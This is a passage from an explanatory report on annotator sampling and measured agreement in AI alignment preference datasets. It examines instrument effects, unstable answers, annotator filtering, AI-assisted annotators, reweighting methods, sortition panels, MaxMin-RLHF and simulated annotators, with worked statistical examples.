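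In every country, people's scores centered on "balanced", but many people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The countries differed little on these prompts, so a developer who recruited equal numbers from all five could still miss much of the variation.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side, and only 41% of the people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions.

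The 41% is a rough estimate. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two dimensions, each participant made only about seven choices on each. Even if people chose among the three prepared responses at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores cover all the prompts, so they vary less by chance. The main analysis also leaves out the times when people chose Llama's default response and so preferred what a model normally writes. Neither problem easily explains why the models lean so consistently to one side while people center on the middle. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values, so the 41% applies only to English.

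### Deliberately different options

Developers usually generate candidate responses by running a model several times with some randomness in its word choice. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this, only 15% of sets of four responses included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values, on average across models. Increasing the randomness did not reliably widen the range of values, because different words can express the same values.

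Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by telling a model to write all four responses at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although they mentioned neither in the instruction.

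A change of this size could noticeably lower measured consensus. Suppose the population from the earlier example splits evenly whenever a traditional response is among the candidates, and otherwise agrees 74.5% of the time. Average agreement would be about 71% with the ordinary candidates and 60% with the varied ones.

The researchers also tested what models can learn from each kind of candidate response. They used prompts from PRISM with three sets of responses: ordinary responses from a single Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and deliberately varied responses from the same Llama model. In place of human annotators, they used the GPT-4o judge described earlier, which always favored one chosen value, such as traditional values. They then tried to teach this preference to two Llama models.

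With ordinary candidates, including those from 21 models, the trained models expressed the chosen value better than the originals only about half the time, close to chance. With varied candidates, the fine-tuned models did so around 70–90% of the time. A fourth method, which showed the model ten examples without further training, also did better with varied candidates.

This is strong evidence of an instrument effect because the judge and its instructions stayed the same while the candidates changed. The pool was in effect one annotator with known values, and training on ordinary candidates still failed to recover those values. The experiment doesn't show that people would like the resulting models, since the same judge labeled the training data and scored the results.

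Community Alignment applies the method to human annotators. At the start of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied responses and a default one from Llama. The 3,603 annotators made 233,319 comparisons and explained their choice in 44% of cases. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, which is enough to tell near-unanimity from an even split, but usually not a 60–40 split from an even one.

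Varied options also change what an agreement score measures. People will probably disagree more about responses written to differ in values than about the answers a chatbot normally gives, so a lower score in Community Alignment than in InstructGPT would not show that Meta's annotators were more divided. The method can reveal disagreement only about values that the model includes in the responses it generates.

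### Answers without a settled opinion behind them

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of such "non-attitudes" to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. For many people and many policy issues, Converse found almost no correlation between answers to the same question at different times.

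Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but asking a better question when preferences are constructed.

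To see how common such answers are, they looked for annotators who had scored similar items differently in two datasets with 100-point scales, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Two items counted as similar if a computer measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, reached 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. A pair counted as inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more, because 15 points was about one standard deviation of an annotator's usual shifts. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

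The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and different responses can deserve different scores. An appendix to the paper uses the same similarity cutoff but counts 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, each with up to four responses to the opening prompt, which would yield up to about 48,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt. The 43,933 pairs may therefore be mostly different answers to the same question, which participants were supposed to score differently.

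Better evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. It's hard to see what value these differences could reflect, though PRISM participants saw several responses together, and a plain greeting may look better beside worse ones.

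For three pairs of reworded prompts that the PluriHarms researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The effect on the pool's average depended on the pair. In two equivalent questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators moved by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost the same (48 and 49) because people moved in both directions. In the reactor pair, the average fell from 80 to 65 because the wording shifted answers mostly in the same direction. Adding annotators would reduce error from shifts that go both ways, but not error from a shift that most annotators share.

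Preference comparisons can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Judgments of "slightly better" were much less stable than judgments of "much better", and the researchers used only the "much better" judgments to test their models. If we ignore ties, people who choose their favorite 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two people with identical preferences and this much noise would also agree only 68% of the time, so low agreement in a pool needn't mean that its members have different values.

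### Does filtering remove noise or opinions?

If unstable answers hide real agreement, a developer might remove the annotators who give them. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms, 18.6% of majority verdicts on harmfulness flipped, as mentioned earlier.

For this test, they grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme, without asking anyone the same question twice. They then divided that variation by how much the same person's scores varied across random groups of prompts of the same size. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied.

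A high ratio can come from answering carelessly, but it can also come from distinguishing carefully between questions. Someone who finds one question about privacy harmless and another dangerous will have widely spread scores within that theme, while someone who rates every privacy question as dangerous will look consistent.

The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, so filtering removed about half of them. They repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict. Using only the more consistent half flipped the full pool's verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Seventeen flips would be 18.6% only if the test covered about 91 prompts. Small groups also flip close verdicts by chance, so the useful comparison would be with a random half of the pool.

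The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. The filter may have corrected an error, since careless people may drift towards the middle of the scale and pull down the scores of harmful prompts. But it may also have removed people who are sincerely more permissive. In an analysis of 97 annotators, race, gender, age, education, income and politics hardly predicted the ratio. A filtered pool could therefore look demographically unchanged even though its members judged harm more strictly.

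Most projects filter annotators on simpler grounds. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare pairs of answers and excluded one whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the rest. Krippendorff's alpha for the remaining five was 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner, so much of the disagreement depended on whether the form offered a tie.

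In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well such filters catch spammers, people who answer without doing the task. They used DICES-350, including the 19 annotators its makers considered unreliable, and a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. They tried three common methods that rank people by their answers, mostly by how well those answers fit everyone else's.

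On DICES-350, two of the methods classified people slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed a few percent of the pool. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method ever did better than removing nobody. Removing more people generally reduced the variety of opinion and moved the average answers away from those of the genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators, but two datasets are too few to establish a general limit.

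The methods struggled partly because most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, which can produce high agreement. Suppose most annotators flag the same 20% of conversations as unsafe. A spammer who always clicks "safe" will agree with them 80% of the time. A careful but strict annotator who flags those and another 30% of conversations will agree only 70% of the time. A filter based on agreement would therefore remove the strict annotator before the spammer, and measured agreement would rise.

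### When annotators ask an AI model

Some annotators now have a model help them answer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what they copied and pasted. They flagged participants for suspected AI use if they both copied the survey's text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per written answer, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants from Prolific and 84% of those from Mechanical Turk.

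Each of these groups had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm which answers came from a model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, and it makes Mechanical Turk a risky source of written answers today. (The Mechanical Turk data in HH-RLHF predates ChatGPT.)

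The suspected AI answers were closer to each other in meaning than the other answers were, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35. They covered more themes but expressed them in more similar ways. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online reported seeing AI-generated ones. About a third of those 44 had noticed strong similarities between different workers' answers, which a researcher unaware of the cause might mistake for consensus.

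Preference comparisons mostly require clicks, and the evidence on clicked answers is less clear. Suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice questions about drones differently from other participants. For example, they were more comfortable with drones filming them in private places such as bedrooms. But only 67% of them passed a reading check that current chatbots answered correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else, so they may have used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly.

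If annotators did copy their choices from similar models, the effect on agreement would depend heavily on how many did so. If a share u of the pool copies the same answer and the rest split evenly between two options, pairwise agreement is 0.5 + u²/2. That is only 50.3% when 8% copy, but 85% when 84% copy. A small amount of copying changes the vote more than it changes agreement, since 8% copying turns an even split into 54–46.

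Developers can also raise agreement by showing annotators a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 people labeled the themes in quotes from community conversations, some with a model's suggestions and some without. The five annotators of each quote unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, but 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance. GPT-4's measured accuracy also rose, from an F1 score of 0.47 (where 1 is perfect) against labels from unaided annotators to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text.

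Annotators with suggestions did not fail the attention checks significantly more often, so the checks would not have revealed the problem. The study used older models and a difficult task with many labels, and suggestions might have less influence on a simple choice between two responses. But it shows that several people can review every item and still largely repeat one model's judgment.

### Is it the pool or the instrument?

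To separate the two effects, a developer can change one thing at a time in a small part of the dataset.

| What changes | What stays the same | What different answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the date | People, wording, responses and order | Unstable or absent preferences |
| The order of the responses | People, wording and responses | Choices based on position |
| The wording, but not its meaning | People and responses | Preferences constructed from the wording |
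| The candidate responses | People and prompts | Agreement that depends on the options |
| The people | Everything else | A pool effect |

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines the first two checks. Annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. That is a wide margin, since two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. The design also could not separate the effect of time from the effect of order.

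Repeats are especially useful because they distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person. Let p be the chance that a particular annotator chooses option 1. If repeated answers are independent, then

repeat agreement − pairwise agreement = 2 × variance of p across annotators.

In the earlier example of two pools that both favor one response 70–30, pairwise agreement is 58% in each. Repeat agreement is 58% in the pool where everyone leans mildly the same way and 100% in the divided pool, where each person always repeats their own answer. In practice, people may remember their first answers, which makes repeat agreement too high and exaggerates the differences between people.

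Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this adds 5–10% to the cost. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to judge an individual, but this seems optimistic for two-way choices. If an annotator's true rate of giving the same answer twice is 68%, the standard error with 20 repeats is about 10 points, so a cutoff would exclude many people by chance. Twenty repeats from each of 100 annotators would measure the pool's overall rate to within about one point.

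One suggested test for the effect of wording is to prepare equivalent versions of 10–15% of items and give each annotator only one version. The developer should assign the versions at random within each demographic group and compare how much each group's answers shift. If new wording moves every group by about the same amount, the problem lies in the questions. If it moves one group much more than another, the gap between the groups depends partly on the wording, and recruiting a better pool will not by itself reveal how far their values differ.

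## Can a skewed pool be corrected after the data are collected?

If a developer knows which groups its annotators belong to, and how large those groups are in the target population, it can give more weight to answers from under-represented groups. Survey researchers routinely do this with skewed samples. Weighting makes the results somewhat less precise, and it works only if the members of each group who took part answered as the other members would have.

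### Reweighting the groups

The simplest method is post-stratification, which gives every annotator this weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool.

Suppose 1,000 annotators judge one item. Of these, 900 belong to group A, and 90% of them choose option 1. The other 100 belong to group B, and 20% of them choose option 1. The target population is half A and half B.

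| | Group A | Group B | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Choose option 1 | 810 | 20 | 830 (83%) |
| Weight | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | |
| Weighted choices for option 1 | 450 | 100 | 550 (55%) |

The correction reduces a large majority to a narrow one. Pairwise agreement falls from about 72% to 50.5%, the true figure for this population.

But each member of B now counts nine times as much as a member of A, so the result depends heavily on 100 people. Statisticians describe the loss with the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. *weightflow* (2026), a paper about survey-weighting software, gives the usual formula, which comes from Leslie Kish:

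effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights.

Here Kish's formula gives an effective size of 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360, so the developer has paid for 1,000 judgments but gets the precision of 360. This is only an approximation. *balance* (2023) points out that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers, whereas here the people with large weights answer differently from everyone else. Calculating the error directly gives an effective size of about 580.

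Few projects have 1,000 annotators per item, and weighting can make the result worse when there are only a handful. If nine members of A and one member of B judge an item, weighting gives the member of B as much influence as the other nine combined. Option 1, which most of the population prefers, then wins the weighted vote outright only about 20% of the time, compared with 99% without weights.

Weighting is therefore better suited to averages over many items, where the quirks of individual members of B tend to cancel out. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that these averages also matter most for training, because a model learns patterns from the whole dataset. The population's views should therefore be represented across items, even if the labels on any one item don't match them.

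Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested post-stratification on training data. They took 3,000 tweets and simulated two equally large groups, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. Each group initially gave six judgments per tweet. The researchers then deleted half of the stricter group's judgments, leaving three per tweet. The weights for this skewed dataset are 0.75 for the more lenient group and 1.5 for the stricter one, a ratio of 1 to 2, so they included each of the stricter group's remaining judgments twice.

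They trained a small language model on each version to predict how likely people were to find new tweets offensive. For the models trained on skewed data, the prediction error increased with the gap between the groups. Duplicating the underrepresented group's judgments brought the error back to about the level of the full dataset. But all the models did about equally well at yes-or-no verdicts, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

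For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the method helped only on contested tweets. The skew was also mild. By Kish's formula, nine judgments with these weights are equivalent to eight equally weighted ones, a much smaller loss than in the example above. The researchers also deleted judgments at random, so the ones that remained were typical of the stricter group, which a real developer can't count on.

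### When the recruits are not typical of their group

The members of B who sign up for annotation work may be unusual. If 60% of those in the pool of 1,000 choose option 1, compared with 20% of group B as a whole, the raw share is now 87%. Post-stratification lowers it to 75%, still 20 points above the true 55%.

The error doesn't show up in the calculation. The weights and Kish's effective sample size are the same as before, and the usual margin of error gives a range of about 70% to 80%. Recruiting another 800 members of B from the same website would only narrow that range without correcting the estimate. If we count this bias as well as random error, the pool is about as accurate as a random sample of six people.

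Weighting relies on an assumption that *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) calls sampling ignorability. Among people with the same recorded traits, whether someone took part must be unrelated to how they would answer. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter give an example that breaks this assumption. A keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes may be more willing to label pictures of possible parking violations, and also quicker to see a violation. Weighting by age and gender would not remove this bias, though weighting by how often people cycle might, but only if the developer had thought to ask. They also mention that some crowdworkers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy, in which case the weights go to the wrong people.

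If group B is missing, its weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, so the developer can't apply post-stratification. A common workaround is to merge the empty group with another one. Merging B into A would give an estimate of 90%, but this assumes that B thinks like A. Without that assumption, anywhere from none to all of B might choose option 1, so the population's figure could be between 45% and 95%. The developer can report that range or state that the dataset covers only group A.

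Real surveys have failed in this way. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. The US Census Bureau's survey had about 75,000 responses per wave. After weighting, it matched the population on age, sex, race and education, but by May 2021 it overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. A survey of Facebook users, which had about 250,000 responses a week but did not weight on race or education, was 17 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people was off by about 4 points. The company that ran it had recruited people by mail and lent tablets to those without internet access.

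Bradley and colleagues estimate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. They explain this with a formula for the error of a survey average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, σ is how much vaccination status varies, and ρ is the correlation between responding to the survey and being vaccinated. With about 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, and σ is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. If we ignore the weights, a correlation of just 0.01 can produce a 16-point error.

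Annotators usually choose to sign up, so the closest comparison is with opt-in online surveys. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, checked more than 30,000 such interviews against 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting, and the best weighting methods removed only about 30% of it.

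Which traits were used in the correction mattered much more than which statistical method was used. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the basic demographics reduced the average error by a further 1.4 points, while more complex methods never reduced it by more than 0.3 points compared with the simplest. On questions about political engagement, adjusting for demographics alone removed 2.9 of the 22.3 points of error, and adjusting for the political traits as well removed 11.7 in total. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people made almost no difference.

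These benchmarks mostly concern people's behavior and circumstances. There is no official count of how many people find a given joke offensive, so the size of the remaining bias in annotation data is unknown. But age, gender and race only weakly predict how an individual annotator will judge an item, so a developer who weights on those traits alone should expect a modest improvement at best.

### Estimating groups with few annotators

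Weighting on more traits soon creates very small groups. Splitting DIVE's 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity by four levels of education would make 120. A pool of 1,000 people would average about eight per combination, and some combinations would be empty.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification is the standard remedy in political polling. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023) traces it to a 1997 paper by Gelman and Little. *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes two steps. Researchers first fit a model that predicts people's answers from their traits, and use it to estimate the average answer for every combination of traits. They then add up these estimates, counting each combination according to its share of the population:

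population estimate = sum over all combinations of (population share × estimated answer).

The first step improves estimates for small groups by also using answers from similar groups. Suppose four older women without degrees all choose option 1, but the model predicts 60% from the answers of other women, other older people and other people without degrees. The model's estimate falls between that 60% and the group's own 100%, and is closer to the group's own figure when more of its members have answered. If groups typically differ from their predictions by about 10 points, a simplified version of the model would estimate 66% from these four people. With 100 people who all chose option 1, it would estimate 92%.

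For the second step, the developer needs population counts for each combination of traits, such as women over 60 without a degree, not just the total number of women and the total number of people over 60. A census can often supply these counts for age and education, but seldom for religion or politics. If the target population is a chatbot's users, perhaps only the company that runs it could find out.

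The method also relies on the same assumption as ordinary post-stratification. If the available members of B are unusual, it will produce roughly the same wrong answer of 75%. If B is absent, the model can still produce an estimate, but its accuracy will depend entirely on how closely B resembles the people who took part.

### Drawing a panel by lottery

A developer can pick a subset of a skewed pool that matches the population instead of weighting the whole pool. Citizens' assemblies do this through sortition, a lottery that must satisfy quotas. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied sortition to the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable preferences.

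The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, each within 10% of that category's share of US adults. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. Many panels of this size were possible, so an algorithm assigned each one a probability, making the lowest chance of selection for any participant as high as possible. The researchers then drew one panel.

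They trained Meta's Llama models on four versions of the data and also tested the untrained model. The "Hard Panel" version used only data from the 145 people drawn. The "Soft Panel" version used everyone's data, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn.

The benchmark was the 75-clause set of principles that about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on in Anthropic's 2023 exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, then ranked the five models' answers to each question by how well they followed the clause. It repeated each ranking five times with the answers in random order. For the largest Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, the last column shows how many of the other four versions each version beat on average.

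| Training data | People | Comparisons | Models beaten (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 61.8% of the time, and it beat the model trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time. The Soft Panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM only 52.0% of the time. The order was the same for two smaller Llama models.

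Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback moves a model towards the public's values, but representativeness may not be the cause of the Hard Panel's substantial lead. They prove that the Soft Panel's training objective is the average of the objectives for all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If the benefit came from matching the population, the Soft Panel should have captured much of it, but it gained only 2 points over an even split. Part of that gain may have come from no longer giving more influence to participants who made more comparisons.

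The models trained on the two smallest datasets did best, possibly because they repeated their data more often. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel model went through its data about 20 times, while the model trained on all of PRISM went through its data twice. The researchers retrained the models on the smaller datasets for fewer steps, so that these models changed about as much as the others, and the ranking stayed the same. But they did not train a model on a random panel of 145 people, which would be the most direct test. They also drew only one representative panel, so the result may depend on who happened to be in it, and the margins of error don't account for that.

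The panel also illustrates the problem with untypical recruits. Only 56 of its 145 members came from the US part of PRISM. The other 89 were people from Britain or elsewhere, each standing in for an American of similar age, religion and education.

### Training for the worst-off group

Even with perfect weights, a large group can outvote a small one. Suppose a developer must choose between Model X, which satisfies 90% of group A and 20% of group B, and Model Y, which satisfies 60% of A and 45% of B. If the population is split evenly between the groups, X satisfies 55% of people and Y satisfies 52.5%, so a developer who maximizes average satisfaction will choose X. A developer who prioritizes the worse-off group will choose Y, because its less satisfied group is at 45% instead of 20%.

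*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) follows the second rule. It trains a separate reward model for each group. At each training step, it finds the group whose reward model gives the language model the lowest score and adjusts the language model to raise that score. If the groups are unknown, an algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats.

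To show why this might be necessary, they trained a single reward model on two simulated groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. This fell to 49%, about chance, when the first group was twice as large, and to 42% when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the first group stayed at about 72% throughout.

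In one test, MaxMin-RLHF produced a model that beat the original 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Ordinary training on the ten-to-one data gave 55% and 45%. But MaxMin-RLHF used equal numbers of each group, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary training on equal groups, which gave 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points.

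In *SharedRep-RLHF* (AAAI 2026), Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz later tested how MaxMin-RLHF performs when the minority is small. They repeated an experiment with film reviews in which the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. They found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF brought it close to parity with the majority. Below that, the minority's reward model had too few examples to learn from, so the method was optimizing for an inaccurate estimate of what the minority wanted.

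The paper's alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, uses the whole dataset to learn features that matter to everyone, and each group's data only to learn how much that group cares about each feature. The table shows how well the final models satisfied the minority in two tasks. A model trained with perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on math problems.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
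|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helps most when the minority is tiny. MaxMin-RLHF did better on the math problems once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because it could then learn the minority's preferences directly.

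The 20% figure is not a general threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues show that the error in a group's reward model depends on how many comparisons the group supplies, not on its share of the total. A 5% minority supplies 50 comparisons in a dataset of 1,000, but 50,000 in a dataset of a million. MaxMin-RLHF's score on the math problems also fell and then rose as the minority grew, which suggests that individual runs varied a good deal by chance.

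Both studies used artificial groups with clear-cut preferences. Real groups overlap and their members disagree with one another, so it would be harder to sort annotators into groups or identify the worst-off group. There is also a moral objection that the worst-off group might be a handful of people who want the model to help with crimes, and the rule would put their wishes ahead of everyone else's. A developer would have to decide which groups deserve this protection, and can't determine that from the data. MaxMin-RLHF also doesn't correct measured consensus, because it is designed to protect people who disagree, not to estimate how many of them there are.

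### Can AI models stand in for missing annotators?

Some groups are hard to recruit from, so a developer may try to simulate their members. The usual method is to give a language model a demographic profile, such as "a 70-year-old woman from rural Kenya", and ask it to answer as that person would.

Recent tests are mostly discouraging for judgments of value. Eckman, Ma and colleagues cite two 2025 studies as evidence that such profiles work less well on subjective tasks: Sun and colleagues' *Sociodemographic prompting is not yet an effective approach for simulating subjective judgments with LLMs* and Orlikowski and colleagues' *Beyond Demographics*. In the second study, demographics hardly helped a model predict the answers of people who were not in its training data, which would include everyone in a missing group.

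The best result for simulation comes from the 2026 study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues discussed earlier. Profiles improved estimates for a whole pool, though perhaps partly for mechanical reasons, and the pool estimate is what matters to a developer who wants to fill a gap. But the remaining error was equivalent to being off by roughly 36 percentage points on the share of people who find an item offensive.

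A simulation can get a group's majority right and still distort the result. Suppose group B is absent from the pool, and the developer fills the gap with simulated members who always give B's most common answer, option 2. In reality, 20% of B would choose option 1. For a population that is half A and half B, the estimated share choosing option 1 is then 45% instead of 55%, so option 2 wrongly appears to have the majority. Two simulated members of B also always agree, while two real members would agree only 68% of the time. To avoid these errors, a simulation has to reproduce the amount of disagreement within a group as well as its majority view.

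Simulated annotators also make a dataset look more precise than it is. The original pool had 900 members of A and 100 typical members of B. Adding 800 simulated members of B, 35% of whom choose option 1, makes the groups equal in size and raises Kish's effective sample size from 360 to 1,800. But the estimate moves from the correct 55% to about 62%. The simulated annotators all share one model's mistakes, which Kish's formula does not account for.

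Eckman, Plank and Kreuter add that models can show many of the same response biases as human annotators. A developer who still wants to use simulation should have real members of the group judge some of the same items, then compare their average answers and level of disagreement with the simulation's. If the simulation is off by a consistent amount, the developer can correct for it. This comparison is impossible if the group has no real annotators.

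## What sampling standards should an alignment dataset meet?

A developer has to decide whom an annotator pool should represent before they can tell whether it is skewed. The target population might be a chatbot's users, a country's citizens, the people a response could hurt, or experts on its subject. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter explicitly leave this question for later work. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) raise it again in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, but don't settle it.

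The choice of which population to sample can determine a label by itself. Suppose a comment mocks a religious group that makes up 2% of a country, and 80% of the group's members but only 20% of everyone else find it harmful. About 21% of all citizens would then find it harmful. The majority label from a representative sample of citizens would be "harmless", while the majority label from a representative sample of the group would be "harmful". Better sampling can't resolve this difference, because each sample accurately reflects its own population.

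### Whose judgments should count?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right sampling standard depends on why a developer consults annotators. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to thousands of cases the designers have no time to review. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of whom they represent, whether or not the decision is correct.

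Coyne reads InstructGPT as an attempt to extend OpenAI's judgment, and for that purpose it made sense to hire people who agreed with the researchers. Screening for agreement would have defeated the purpose if OpenAI had wanted to learn what the public thinks. The table builds on Coyne's recommendations for four kinds of question.

| Question | Whose judgment | Why | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
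| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The developer's, with advice from users | There is no correct tone, and the company has a stake in how its product talks | People who can apply the developer's style guide, or a sample of users |
| Is this song lyric offensive? | The community's | Its standards determine what counts as offensive | A representative sample, with extra members of any group the lyric targets |
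| Should the chatbot take a position on a political controversy? | Citizens' | Reasonable people disagree, and the answer affects all of them | A random, representative sample |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Experts' | There is a fact to get right | People with the relevant knowledge |

The political row is the most debatable. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but thinks that declining raises a question of democratic legitimacy, so citizens should decide. If most citizens wanted the chatbot to decline, a user who asked a simple factual question would not get the answer. A developer could reasonably keep well-documented facts out of the vote and ask citizens only how the chatbot should discuss them.

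One response can raise several of these questions. An answer about abortion pills, for example, might give a dose and also mention moral objections. Coyne therefore recommends annotating each aspect of a response separately, with different annotators and instructions. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each aspect counts. Coyne replies that a single overall preference already weights the aspects implicitly.

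Separating the questions also helps answer the objection that expertise matters more than representation, especially for safety. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter themselves say that expertise matters more for niche tasks. A biologist can estimate how much a response would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen far better than a random citizen can. But the decision to refuse also depends on how much risk is acceptable in exchange for helping students and doctors, and biologists are not experts on that. A safety dataset should therefore record estimates of risk separately from judgments about how much risk is acceptable.

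Experts can also share blind spots. Coyne cites the philosophical view that people exposed to a harm may recognize it when outsiders don't. This is a reason to want a wide range of annotators even for questions with a factual answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher likewise argue that disagreement is useful in objective tasks, but they add that belonging to a demographic group is different from having the relevant perspective. A developer checking whether a response would help a stalker would probably learn more from people who have been stalked, or who work with victims, than from a quota of women.

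### Recruiting people without selecting their opinions

A dataset's documentation should name both the developer's target population and the sampling frame. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* takes this recommendation from survey research, along with setting quotas for important groups and recruiting through several channels. If the target population is adults in Brazil and the frame is the English-speaking members of a survey website, naming both lets readers see who is missing.

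The question should match the population too. "Do you find this offensive?" asks annotators for their own view, while "Would most people find this offensive?" asks them to predict other people's. Suppose 60% of people find a joke offensive and everyone knows it. Two annotators will agree 52% of the time on the first wording and 100% of the time on the second. Coyne thinks many instructions leave annotators unsure whether to report their own view, their community's or the company's, and that this may partly explain why they so often disagree.

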